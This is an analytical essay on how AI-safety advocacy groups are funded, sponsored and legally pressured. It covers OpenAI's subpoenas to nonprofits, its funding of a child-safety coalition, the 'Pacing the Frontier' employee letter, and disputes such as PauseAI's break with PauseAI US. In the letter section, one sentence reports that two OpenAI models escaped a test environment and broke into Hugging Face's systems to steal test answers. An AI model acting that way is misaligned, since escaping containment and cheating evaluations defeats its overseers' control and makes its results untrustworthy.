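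Two of the fourteen organisations listed at the coalition's March launch resigned when they learned of OpenAI's involvement, and another first heard of it from the Standard. An organiser quoted in Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* did not want to accuse the coalition of outright lying but called its emails "pretty misleading". According to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French account of the affair, coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on AI and child safety. Their reply does not explain why the coalition left OpenAI's name off its website.

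Other advocates knew about OpenAI's role and objected to the ballot measure itself. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a letter in March asking OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC thought the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were then suing OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. If EPIC is right, OpenAI would have paid $10 million for a law that might save it much more in court, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI backed the measure because it agreed with the advocates.

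A coalition funded only by OpenAI could hardly have opposed the company. Common Sense Media could, since it had already opposed the company for a year. But the partnership has already been useful to OpenAI, which cited its joint announcement with Common Sense Media in a letter to Newsom about a later bill, SB 1119.

OpenAI offered better terms that November, when it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. OpenAI itself announced the gift, and the researchers will keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. An advocacy group seeking OpenAI's money could ask for similar terms.

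### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test.

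More than 1,200 people signed within about a day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By Andrew Trask's count, which uses the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn, almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google and DeepMind's (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

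Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Neither company offered money with its endorsement or promised to slow down. According to The Decoder, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped organise the letter. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before.

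Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement between bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her they "don't want a pause". PauseAI can cite the letter to officials as evidence that people inside the companies are frightened, but the officials can reply that those people asked for something much milder.

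Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accused the letter of "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, which says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Zvi thinks the vagueness was necessary to get so many important people to sign. He is probably right, since the signatories disagree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee who signed said he opposed stopping.

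Endorsing the letter did not end criticism from employees. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training, partly in response to growing concern. The Hugging Face break-in would have given OpenAI a strong reason to do this even without the letter, so it is hard to know how much influence the letter had.

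The politics of OpenAI's leaders also complicate its endorsement. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants much lighter regulation. After employees complained, OpenAI said in a June statement that it did not direct the super PAC. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group that Leading the Future funds, had told the publication that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company has paid for any of it. Even if they are right, advocates who welcome OpenAI's support for pacing might find its president funding adverts against candidates who would vote for pacing.

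### Does company money do more good than harm?

The main argument against company money is that it discredits the people who accept it, as the experiments on funder disclosure would suggest. An opponent of AI regulation can say that Public First Action is simply Anthropic's weapon against OpenAI. Reporters already describe the group in similar terms. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler call it "tied to rival AI lab Anthropic", and NDTV Profit describes both sides as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money".

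Groups that take AI companies' money can reply that they would lose without it. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 elections. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz together gave $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans. AI safety groups cannot match that spending with volunteers and small donations.

The midterm results only partly support this reply. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, including those who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, 41 of 48, but it had chosen many candidates in safe seats. Public First also spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost his primary to a candidate who had $8 million of help from the other side. It was a very good year for Democrats, so some of Public First's candidates would probably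 have won without its help. Because Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections, the need to match Leading the Future is a better argument for taking money from individuals than from the company.

Needing the money is a weaker justification for accepting it in the child-safety case. Common Sense Media had already got a bill through the California legislature despite OpenAI's lobbying, and the bill lacked only the governor's signature. The group may have needed OpenAI to drop its opposition more than it needed the company's $10 million. The money also did some of the damage that critics of company funding predict. Better disclosure would have saved the two groups that resigned from embarrassment, but it would not have persuaded everyone to join. Josh Golin of FairPlay for Kids declined once he knew of OpenAI's role, because he didn't want the company writing its own rules for how it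 deals with children.

New America's experience suggests a different danger. Google's money paid for much besides Open Markets, so colleagues who had never written about monopolies had reason to wish Lynn were quieter. Public First Action could face the same pressure if it pays its education staff with Anthropic's money.

The employee letter supported advocates without creating this kind of dependence. Some critics still dismissed it as a ploy for profit, according to Zvi, but nobody could say that Anthropic had paid OpenAI's scientists to sign it. Any campaigner can quote the letter, even one about to demand something that Anthropic would strongly oppose.

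PauseAI wants to halt AI development, so it could not expect $40 million from Anthropic even if it were willing to take the money. Company gifts will mostly go to advocates who ask for things like transparency and testing, as the Ford Foundation's grants went mostly to moderate civil rights groups. Politicians might then mistake those demands for the whole movement's.

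## Who protects an advocacy group under legal attack?

A small campaign can find an AI company's lawyers as hard to deal with as its money. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Recipients of such subpoenas have to search their files and hand over the documents described, or give a legal reason for refusing. OpenAI did not sue the groups, but responding in full could have cost the smallest of them more than a year's income.

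### The OpenAI subpoenas

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, and in 2024 he sued it over its plan to become a for-profit company. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for it. OpenAI countersued in April. According to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, it claimed that Musk had tried to harm it through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". Its lawyers then looked for evidence that Musk, or Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, was also behind the campaigns against its restructuring.

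OpenAI subpoenaed seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, lists them as The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the San Francisco Foundation, the consumer watchdog Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also served some of their leaders personally. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with his subpoena.

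OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode, which Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, his associates or the takeover bid. The other three went much further, asking for the donor, date and amount of every gift to Encode; every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance or structure; and everything on SB 53, the California AI transparency bill that Encode was supporting and the legislature was still debating.

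The subpoena to The Midas Project covered the group's donors and any document about OpenAI's structure or possible investors, but did not mention SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said this amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public it had spoken to about the restructuring. He had reason to worry about disclosing those names, because The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff.

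OpenAI said it wanted to know who was paying its critics, and its attorney Ann O'Leary wanted to find out whether those backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Some of the evidence was very thin. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street.

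Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Ekō had campaigned against Musk that year with a Times Square billboard showing him in a crown. FLI was a more reasonable target because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, although the donation was a decade old and publicly known.

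OpenAI also had some reason to look at Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Kwon argued that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. Ray Seilie, a litigator, thought OpenAI was probably sincere, because it could have made Calvin spend a day answering questions under oath but asked only for documents.

But OpenAI could have learned whether Musk funded Encode without reading Encode's messages about SB 53. It may well have believed in the conspiracy and also wanted to see how its opponents lobbied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep groups busy searching their email so they would have less time to lobby the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were about to decide whether to object to the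 restructuring.

### What the courts decided

In late August, Musk's lawyers complained to the court about OpenAI's demands for evidence, calling them "expansive discovery". OpenAI's lawyers replied that their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025). That month, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's bid to buy the company said the court was reconsidering because of how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". A magistrate judge then blocked further discovery on the bid and any role Meta had in it, at least for now (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

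This removed one of OpenAI's reasons for questioning small nonprofits, but OpenAI still served FLI on 2 October, more than a month later.

No judge seems to have ruled on the subpoenas served on the nonprofits themselves, apparently because OpenAI never asked one to enforce them. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Kwon wrote that month that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

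OpenAI completed its restructuring later in October. Neither attorney general had objected, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Musk's case went to trial the next spring, and on 18 May 2026 the jury rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, though Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. Because the verdict was about the filing deadline, it did not settle whether the subpoenas had been proper.

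OpenAI is now also a possible funder of its critics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy values the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of the restructured company, at $130 billion and lists the subpoenas among the reasons other nonprofits are uneasy about it. A charity that hopes for a grant might hesitate to sign the next open letter.

### What each group could do about it

The San Francisco Foundation is one of the largest community foundations in the United States, with well over a billion dollars, so it could respond calmly to the subpoena. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that the subpoena was a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy. The foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk. Bell thought the subpoenas were a distraction from the restructuring, and the foundation linked to NBC's report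 on its website.

Encode had three full-time employees, but one was a lawyer. It also found outside lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He still called the period the most stressful of his professional life.

The Midas Project had only Johnston and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, which OpenAI could have seen from the group's tax return. Johnston was travelling in California when a process server knocked at his home in Oklahoma, and OpenAI's two 15-page subpoenas reached him by email. He found a lawyer, talked with other recipients, and learned that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for.

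Afterwards, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one blamed the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This is Johnston's account, and insurers do not usually explain such decisions in public. But it is easy to believe, because a one-person group just subpoenaed by one of the world's most valuable companies is a poor risk at almost any premium it could afford.

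Publicity also gave the groups some protection. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to describe the subpoena in a widely read thread. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded, "this doesn't seem great." OpenAI would have looked worse if it had gone to court to get Encode's emails. But Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* Johnston's claim that the press coverage put the insurers off.

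### Lawyers

A group that receives a subpoena needs a lawyer first, mainly because most founders have never heard of the cheapest response, a written objection. Under the federal rules, someone who is not a party to the lawsuit can object, normally within 14 days, and then withhold the documents they objected to unless the other side gets a court order. The judge has to protect them from significant expense, and the hearing is usually in a court near them, so OpenAI might have had to send lawyers to Oklahoma to pursue Johnston.

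A founder who doesn't know that a subpoena can be answered with an objection letter could spend weeks copying emails, or miss the deadline and lose the right to object. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the searches would be expensive and that asking a court to cancel a subpoena could cost just as much. An objection letter costs far less, and it seems to have been enough in Encode's case.

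Free legal help is hardest to find in a dispute with a large company. A law firm generally can't act against a client without that client's permission, and big firms that offer free work may already represent an AI company or its investors. The OpenAI (2025) counterclaims list at least seven lawyers from two large firms, Morrison & Foerster and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, more than twice as many people as worked full-time at Encode.

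A sponsor's in-house lawyers may have a conflict of interest too. A university's lawyer represents the university, so if a student group wants to fight a subpoena and the university wants the matter to end quickly, the group needs its own lawyer. Several subpoena recipients can share the cost by hiring one firm, or they can keep separate lawyers who exchange drafts under a confidentiality agreement.

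### Insurance and indemnity

General liability insurance covers things like a bystander's broken leg at a rally. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims that a group's leaders ran it badly, and media liability insurance covers claims such as defamation. These policies may not pay for a lawyer to answer a subpoena, because many apply only when someone makes a claim against the policyholder. Some insurers offer subpoena cover as an add-on, but a group has to buy it before the legal trouble starts, probably when it feels least able to spare the money.

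A group that is legally part of its sponsor may be able to use the sponsor's insurance policy, which would avoid the difficulty Johnston had in buying one alone. The insurer can still raise the premium or exclude the group when the policy is renewed. Even a respectable owner can lose coverage, as when insurers cancelled policies on church-owned cars used by the Montgomery boycotters.

Indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's losses. A foundation could promise to pay a campaign's legal costs if someone sues the campaign or subpoenas its records. This protects the campaign only if the foundation has enough money to pay and the wording covers the cost in question. A promise to cover "judgments", for example, would not pay for a lawyer's objection letter. In fiscal sponsorship agreements, it is often the group that promises to compensate the sponsor for any losses the group causes.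 A campaign with $20,000 in the bank should know if it has made this promise, even though it can't do much to honour it.

### Laws against silencing lawsuits

Most American states have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which a company or official brings to punish critics with legal costs, whether or not it expects to win. Under California's law, the critic can ask the court early on to strike the claim. The plaintiff then has to show that the claim has a real chance of success. Discovery normally stops until the court rules, and a critic who wins can recover legal fees.

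If OpenAI had sued Johnston in California for defamation over *The OpenAI Files*, he could have used this law. It didn't help him against the subpoena, because OpenAI had made no claim against him that a court could strike out. A company that is already in a lawsuit with somebody else can therefore burden its critics with subpoenas without facing these laws. There is no federal law of this kind, and several states have none, so an advocate's protection depends partly on where the company can sue.

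### Keeping members and donors private

The most important legal protection for the names in a group's files comes from the civil rights movement. In 1956, when Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP, a state court ordered the association to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP named its officers but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000. Members who had been publicly identified earlier had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, and in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court unanimously held that forcing the association to disclose its list would violate its members' freedom of association.

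The Supreme Court extended this protection to charities' donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), which struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. The protection also applies in lawsuits between private parties, because a court order is an act of government. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California applied it to a campaign's internal messages. A group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere.

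This protection applies to a subpoena served on a third party. It gave Encode a strong reason to withhold its full list of funders, most of whom had no conceivable connection with Musk. Zvi reached the same conclusion in what he calls an "amateur" analysis, done with help from OpenAI's GPT-5, though he thought OpenAI could reasonably ask about gifts from Musk himself.

The protection is weaker for other things that OpenAI wanted. *Perry* covered private messages within a campaign, and an email to a legislator's office goes outside it. Encode's better objection to the SB 53 request was that the bill had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit. A group also has to show that disclosure would do harm, which is difficult if it already lists its donors on its website. The NAACP won its case but could not operate in Alabama for eight years, until 1964, and few AI safety groups could survive a ban that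 long.

### When a sponsor makes things worse

A company in a legal dispute with an advocacy group can separately subpoena the group's fiscal sponsor, which has the group's grant agreements, receipts and perhaps timesheets. The sponsor might hand over documents that the group would have fought to withhold, either because the sponsor's lawyers are cautious or because it has little interest in the dispute. If the group is legally part of the sponsor, the sponsor also decides how to answer subpoenas for the group's records. A founder can ask for a clause in the sponsorship agreement that requires the sponsor to give the group notice of any subpoena and time to object.

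The sponsor's other projects may also have to pay. Effective Ventures, for example, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The projects inside Effective Ventures were exposed to the dispute whether or not they had received any of the money.

A rich sponsor can pay for a group's legal defence, but it may also be the reason the group needs one, because opponents can use a sponsor's connections against the group. OpenAI listed FLI beside Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg in its questions to Encode, so Encode had to account for its contacts with another nonprofit that OpenAI distrusted. A campaign funded by FLI would have had even more to explain.

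On 6 April 2026 OpenAI's Kwon also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts to stop the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The letter concerned Musk, not the nonprofits, but an investigation of him could have reached the same groups if investigators thought he had funded them. The groups would have found an attorney general harder to ignore than OpenAI.

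### Protest groups and arrests

Stop AI needs a different kind of help because its members plan actions that will get them arrested. San Francisco prosecutors charged several of them over blockades at OpenAI's offices, and the city's public defender represented them. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman to serve him with a subpoena to testify at their trial, a rare case of a small AI safety group using a subpoena against OpenAI.

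Public defenders are free, but they represent only people who are charged with crimes and can't afford a lawyer. If OpenAI sued Stop AI for the cost of a day's lost work, the group's members would have to find another lawyer.

An institution will rarely agree in advance to cover what Stop AI does. California law does not let insurers pay for losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, and blocking a door is wilful. A promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void in California if the person knows the act is unlawful. A charity that agreed would also risk its tax status. In 1975 the IRS ruled that a peace group did not qualify as a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) because it mainly organised demonstrations at which it urged people to break local laws.

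In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million to Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, over the Standing Rock protests of 2016 and 2017. The judge later cut this to about $345 million. Greenpeace said that Indigenous groups had led the protests and that its own part was small. One of the three defendants, Greenpeace Fund, mainly raises money and makes grants. North Dakota has no law against SLAPPs, so Greenpeace could not use one to end the case early. A foundation's lawyer who knows about this verdict will probably advise against funding a blockade, even if the grant would pay only for a training session.

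A sponsor may also fear a federal investigation. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that told agencies to investigate the funders of organised political violence. The memorandum does not mention AI, and a sit-in at an office door is not violence. But after the alleged Stop AI threat against OpenAI's offices two months later, a cautious trustee would not want to have to convince the FBI that a group's protests were nonviolent.

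A group that keeps to lawful protest is much safer to sponsor. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the organisers of a Mississippi boycott were not liable for other people's violence unless they had authorised or approved it. A charity that hosted PauseAI would not have been liable for the attack on Altman's house just because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, though it might still have had to answer questions about the attack.

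Institutions have found ways to help protesters who break the law. In May 1963 the United Auto Workers and other unions provided $160,000 in bail for civil rights demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama. Courts normally return bail if the defendants appear, so the unions risked less than they would have by donating the same amount. The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate groups, says it pays only for lawful activities such as recruitment and training. This frees other money for blockades without the fund itself paying for a crime.

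California law also treats help after an arrest differently from a promise beforehand. An agreement to indemnify someone for something they have already done is valid even if they knew it was wrong, unless it was a felony. A church or union could therefore offer to pay a Stop AI member's fine after a misdemeanour conviction, as long as it had not promised to do so before the protest.

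## What happens when a sponsor and its group disagree?

A sponsor can withdraw its support. A church that pays one protester's fine, for example, can refuse to pay the next. Most disagreements probably stay private, because the sponsor hints at what it wants and the group goes along. The public disputes are likely to be the worst ones, but they show what a sponsor can do to a group and what protections the group could have arranged beforehand.

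### From advice to termination

A sponsor usually starts with advice. ARC–Southeast, an American abortion fund, published a letter of solidarity with Palestinians while it had a grant from the Schusterman foundation. According to Jewish Currents (2024), a sympathetic employee of the foundation warned the fund's staff in an unofficial meeting that the letter had put their funding at risk. Even a well-meant warning like this may lead a group to keep quiet next time without the foundation asking it to.

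Sponsors can also set conditions on what a group says. This is easiest when the group is legally part of the sponsor, because the sponsor is then responsible for what the group publishes. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, was part of the charity Effective Ventures (EV). Someone commenting on the fund's behalf under a report on its grants explained that parts of the appendix were a compromise with "other parties at EV" and might confuse readers. Readers still did not learn what the fund would have written by itself.

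A delay can do as much damage as a refusal if the group has little money saved. PauseAI's British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, its money from the central organisation would last only until mid-2026, with nothing confirmed after that. A sponsor could put pressure on such a chapter just by delaying the renewal. Not all delays are deliberate, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) warns applicants that checks on a charity can hold up payment by one to three months, so a group waiting for a late grant may not know whether its sponsor is displeased.

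A sponsor can also stop paying. 18 Million Rising, an Asian American advocacy group, lost a quarter of its budget after a dispute with the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund over what one Instagram post meant. Wellspring contacted the group about its funding in January 2025. Celosia (2025), who raises money for the group, says that a single solidarity statement had prompted a review. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit a Quarter of Its Budget* reports that the funder's board objected to a post about Palestinians "rising up", not to the wider campaign. The board read the post as welcoming the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The group's executive director sharply denied this and pointed out that the post ended by calling for an end to both Islamophobia and antisemitism.

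Some sponsors keep paying but withdraw their name. The Schusterman foundation sent ARC–Southeast's next instalment through another organisation's donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities. ARC–Southeast's staff guessed that the foundation no longer wanted to be associated with them. A public disavowal does more harm because it signals to other funders that something is wrong. Groups also disavow their own members. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that after the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, Stop AI said it had removed two prominent members the year before. One was a cofounder who had disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence.

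Termination is the last step in a dispute, and it is hardest on a group that operates inside its sponsor. Barry Lynn's Open Markets team spent two months negotiating its exit from New America, but Lynn lost his job before the two sides had agreed on terms.

### Harm in both directions

A group can lose a sponsor without having done anything new. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, gave nothing in 2025 to FWD.us, the immigration reform group Zuckerberg co-founded, and has given up its seat on the group's board. It had supplied more than half of the roughly $400 million FWD.us had received since 2013. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg's nonprofit cuts ties with the immigration advocacy group he co-founded* (2025) connects the split with Donald Trump's return to power. The Initiative had also been moving its money towards science for some time, so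 politics may be only part of the reason. FWD.us had to replace its biggest donor while its opponents were in government.

Effective Ventures housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects within its own organization. Because the projects shared a board and lawyers, Effective Ventures' $26.8 million settlement with the FTX estate harmed all of them.

The trustees also had a case, because they had to protect all the projects at once. The projects had joined a shared organization because it gave them staff and legal status cheaply, but if one had said something careless about FTX in public, the estate's lawyers could have used it against the others. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in January 2023 and concluded nearly two years later that the trustees had acted diligently. By then Effective Ventures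 had decided that its projects should become independent. Some took more than a year to leave because each needed its own legal entity, board and payroll.

Sponsors have reason to fear groups as well. *Inside Job* (Mintz, 2026) sets out the legal risks for American foundations that fund work the Trump administration dislikes. The IRS could stretch a doctrine from *Bob Jones University v. United States*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court let it remove a university's tax exemption over racial discrimination. It could also accuse a foundation of supporting illegal activity. A foundation with a billion dollars has far more to lose than a group with a $100,000 grant, so its lawyers may tell it to drop the group even if they expect to win.

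### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US broke with each other over how to talk about people. PauseAI US was always a separate legal entity that did its own fundraising, but PauseAI's website used to present it as one of the national organisations in its network, so a visitor could easily have taken it for a branch.

In 2026 PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He wrote that PauseAI condemns harmful actions but does not attack anyone's character, because it considers such attacks contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. He also thought a movement could not win by vilifying the people it needed to persuade. He criticized only the leaders, and invited American volunteers to keep working with PauseAI.

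Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has written that working for the AI companies or defending them is wrong, and that their employees should face something like the Nuremberg trials. She thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that calling people out brings in donors and recruits. In the title of her reply to the break, she compared the two organisations to the feuding rebel groups in a Monty Python film and rejected the idea that they should simply make peace.

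PauseAI's decision is easier to defend than its reasoning. If the head of an AI company has broken several promises, his character matters because it bears on whether anyone should trust his next one. It is also strange to treat an insult as a form of violence. But whether or not PauseAI's principle was sound, people kept attributing Elmore's statements to the organisation. One person wrote that they had been reluctant to join its British chapter because they thought all of PauseAI endorsed her approach. PauseAI could not control what she said, and it was losing members as a result.

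The disavowal did not settle who could use the name, and Elmore still ran PauseAI US under it that autumn. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who volunteers for the group, she stressed that its full name was "PauseAI US" and that there were PauseAIs in other countries. She also said that her volunteers had recently traveled to meet congressional staff, and that offices were suddenly asking for detailed help with legislation, which she credited to an Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation. Her account and Shapira's are both partisan, but they suggest that congressional offices either had not heard about the break or did not care.

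PauseAI can revoke the licence under which its chapters use its name, but it only disowned PauseAI US. It may never have had such an agreement with Elmore's group, and even a signed one can fail in an American court. The Freecycle Network, which helps people give away unwanted things, let thousands of local groups use its name with very little supervision. When it tried to stop a group in Sunnyvale, California, from using the name, the group sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Network had lost its trademark rights because it had not controlled how the local groups used the trademark. If PauseAI took PauseAI US to court, it might face the same argument, and it would have to spend money raised for campaigning on lawyers.

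### Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund stop paying for advocacy?

After the break became public, a commenter in an online discussion of Fournes's email blamed funders for it. The commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, even jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. According to the commenter, PauseAI had become so afraid of offending its funders that it stopped criticising people altogether.

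The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for its 2026 round contain no ban on advocacy. They invite legislative advocacy on animal welfare and policy advocacy on climate change, though in rounds separate from the main one. The rules do not mention violence.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations are stronger evidence that it has not shut out advocacy. The fund recommended that PauseAI's central organisation receive $1,017,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, together about two and a half times everything PauseAI had spent since 2023. It also recommended $38,000 for PauseAI's German chapter and $23,000 for Humans in Control.

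The commenter could still have been right about an earlier stage. The fund's assessors change from round to round, and someone may have told PauseAI earlier in the year that it had no chance. The fund had also estimated $14 million to $28 million for the main round, with Tallinn as the funder, but recommended $63.64 million after Moskovitz joined. With the extra money, it might have been able to afford a group in September that assessors would have rejected in April.

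PauseAI US does not appear on the 2026 list. It may have been rejected, or it may not have applied. In 2024, after several smaller grants from the same fund, it received nothing in the main round, which PauseAI US (2024) said it had not expected. The fund gives no feedback to applicants it rejects, so Elmore could only guess at the reason. This policy helps the fund avoid many arguments, but a frightened group may guess wrong and follow a rule the fund never had.

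PauseAI got its $1.5 million close to the time it disowned Elmore, and a funder worried about violent language would have found the group easier to support after the break. That doesn't establish that the money was a reward. Neither the list nor the rules show that anyone asked for the break, and PauseAI had its own reasons to want it.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of donors, not because of any public quarrel with a sponsor. It was a 501(c)(4) that asked Congress to require outside audits of AI companies and create a government office that could block dangerous models. That spring, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that its traditional funders had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days.

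Green-Lowe thought the Center had done well. In less than two years, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and published a model bill, and three offices had accepted its edits to their own bills. He warned that closing the Center would damage its relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates. He also planned a series of posts arguing that people worried about AI spend too much on research and too little on advocacy.

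Funders seldom explain a refusal in public, so any account of their reasons is mostly guesswork. A sceptical funder could have pointed out that none of the bills the Center edited had passed, which Green-Lowe attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. The Center also began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. The problem may instead have been its legal form. Donors cannot take a tax deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules require nonprofit applicants to be charities or have a charity as their sponsor.

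The remedy depended on which of these was true. If funders doubted the Center's results, more time might have helped. If they couldn't easily pay a 501(c)(4), the Center could have set up a charity for its research papers, podcasts and briefings. Because the refusal came without reasons, Green-Lowe couldn't tell which problem to fix, and he had only a month to fix it.

### Humans First

Humans First lobbies for AI regulation and began with a bipartisan message. The Dossier, which is hostile to the group, reports that in April 2026 Humans First made the Republican activist Amy Kremer its chair and decided to work only with conservatives, and that its progressive staff were to leave and start their own organisation. The Dossier cites the group's own announcement for these changes, which makes them more believable than The Dossier's other claims.

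The Dossier calls Humans First a front for effective altruists. It says the people who incorporated the group did so while employed at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Even if that is correct, it does not show that the Center ran Humans First or that any of the $12 million reached the group. People often start organisations while working elsewhere. The Dossier also argues that a real movement would have rebelled against such a sudden change of politics. But the members most likely to object could have left with the progressive half, and a young group may not have had many members.

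The split has a simpler explanation. A conservative activist will probably trust Kremer more if she doesn't have to answer for progressive colleagues, and those colleagues will find it easier to recruit without her. But neither half could still say it represents people across the political spectrum, and if they keep sharing donors, critics will go on treating them as one organisation.

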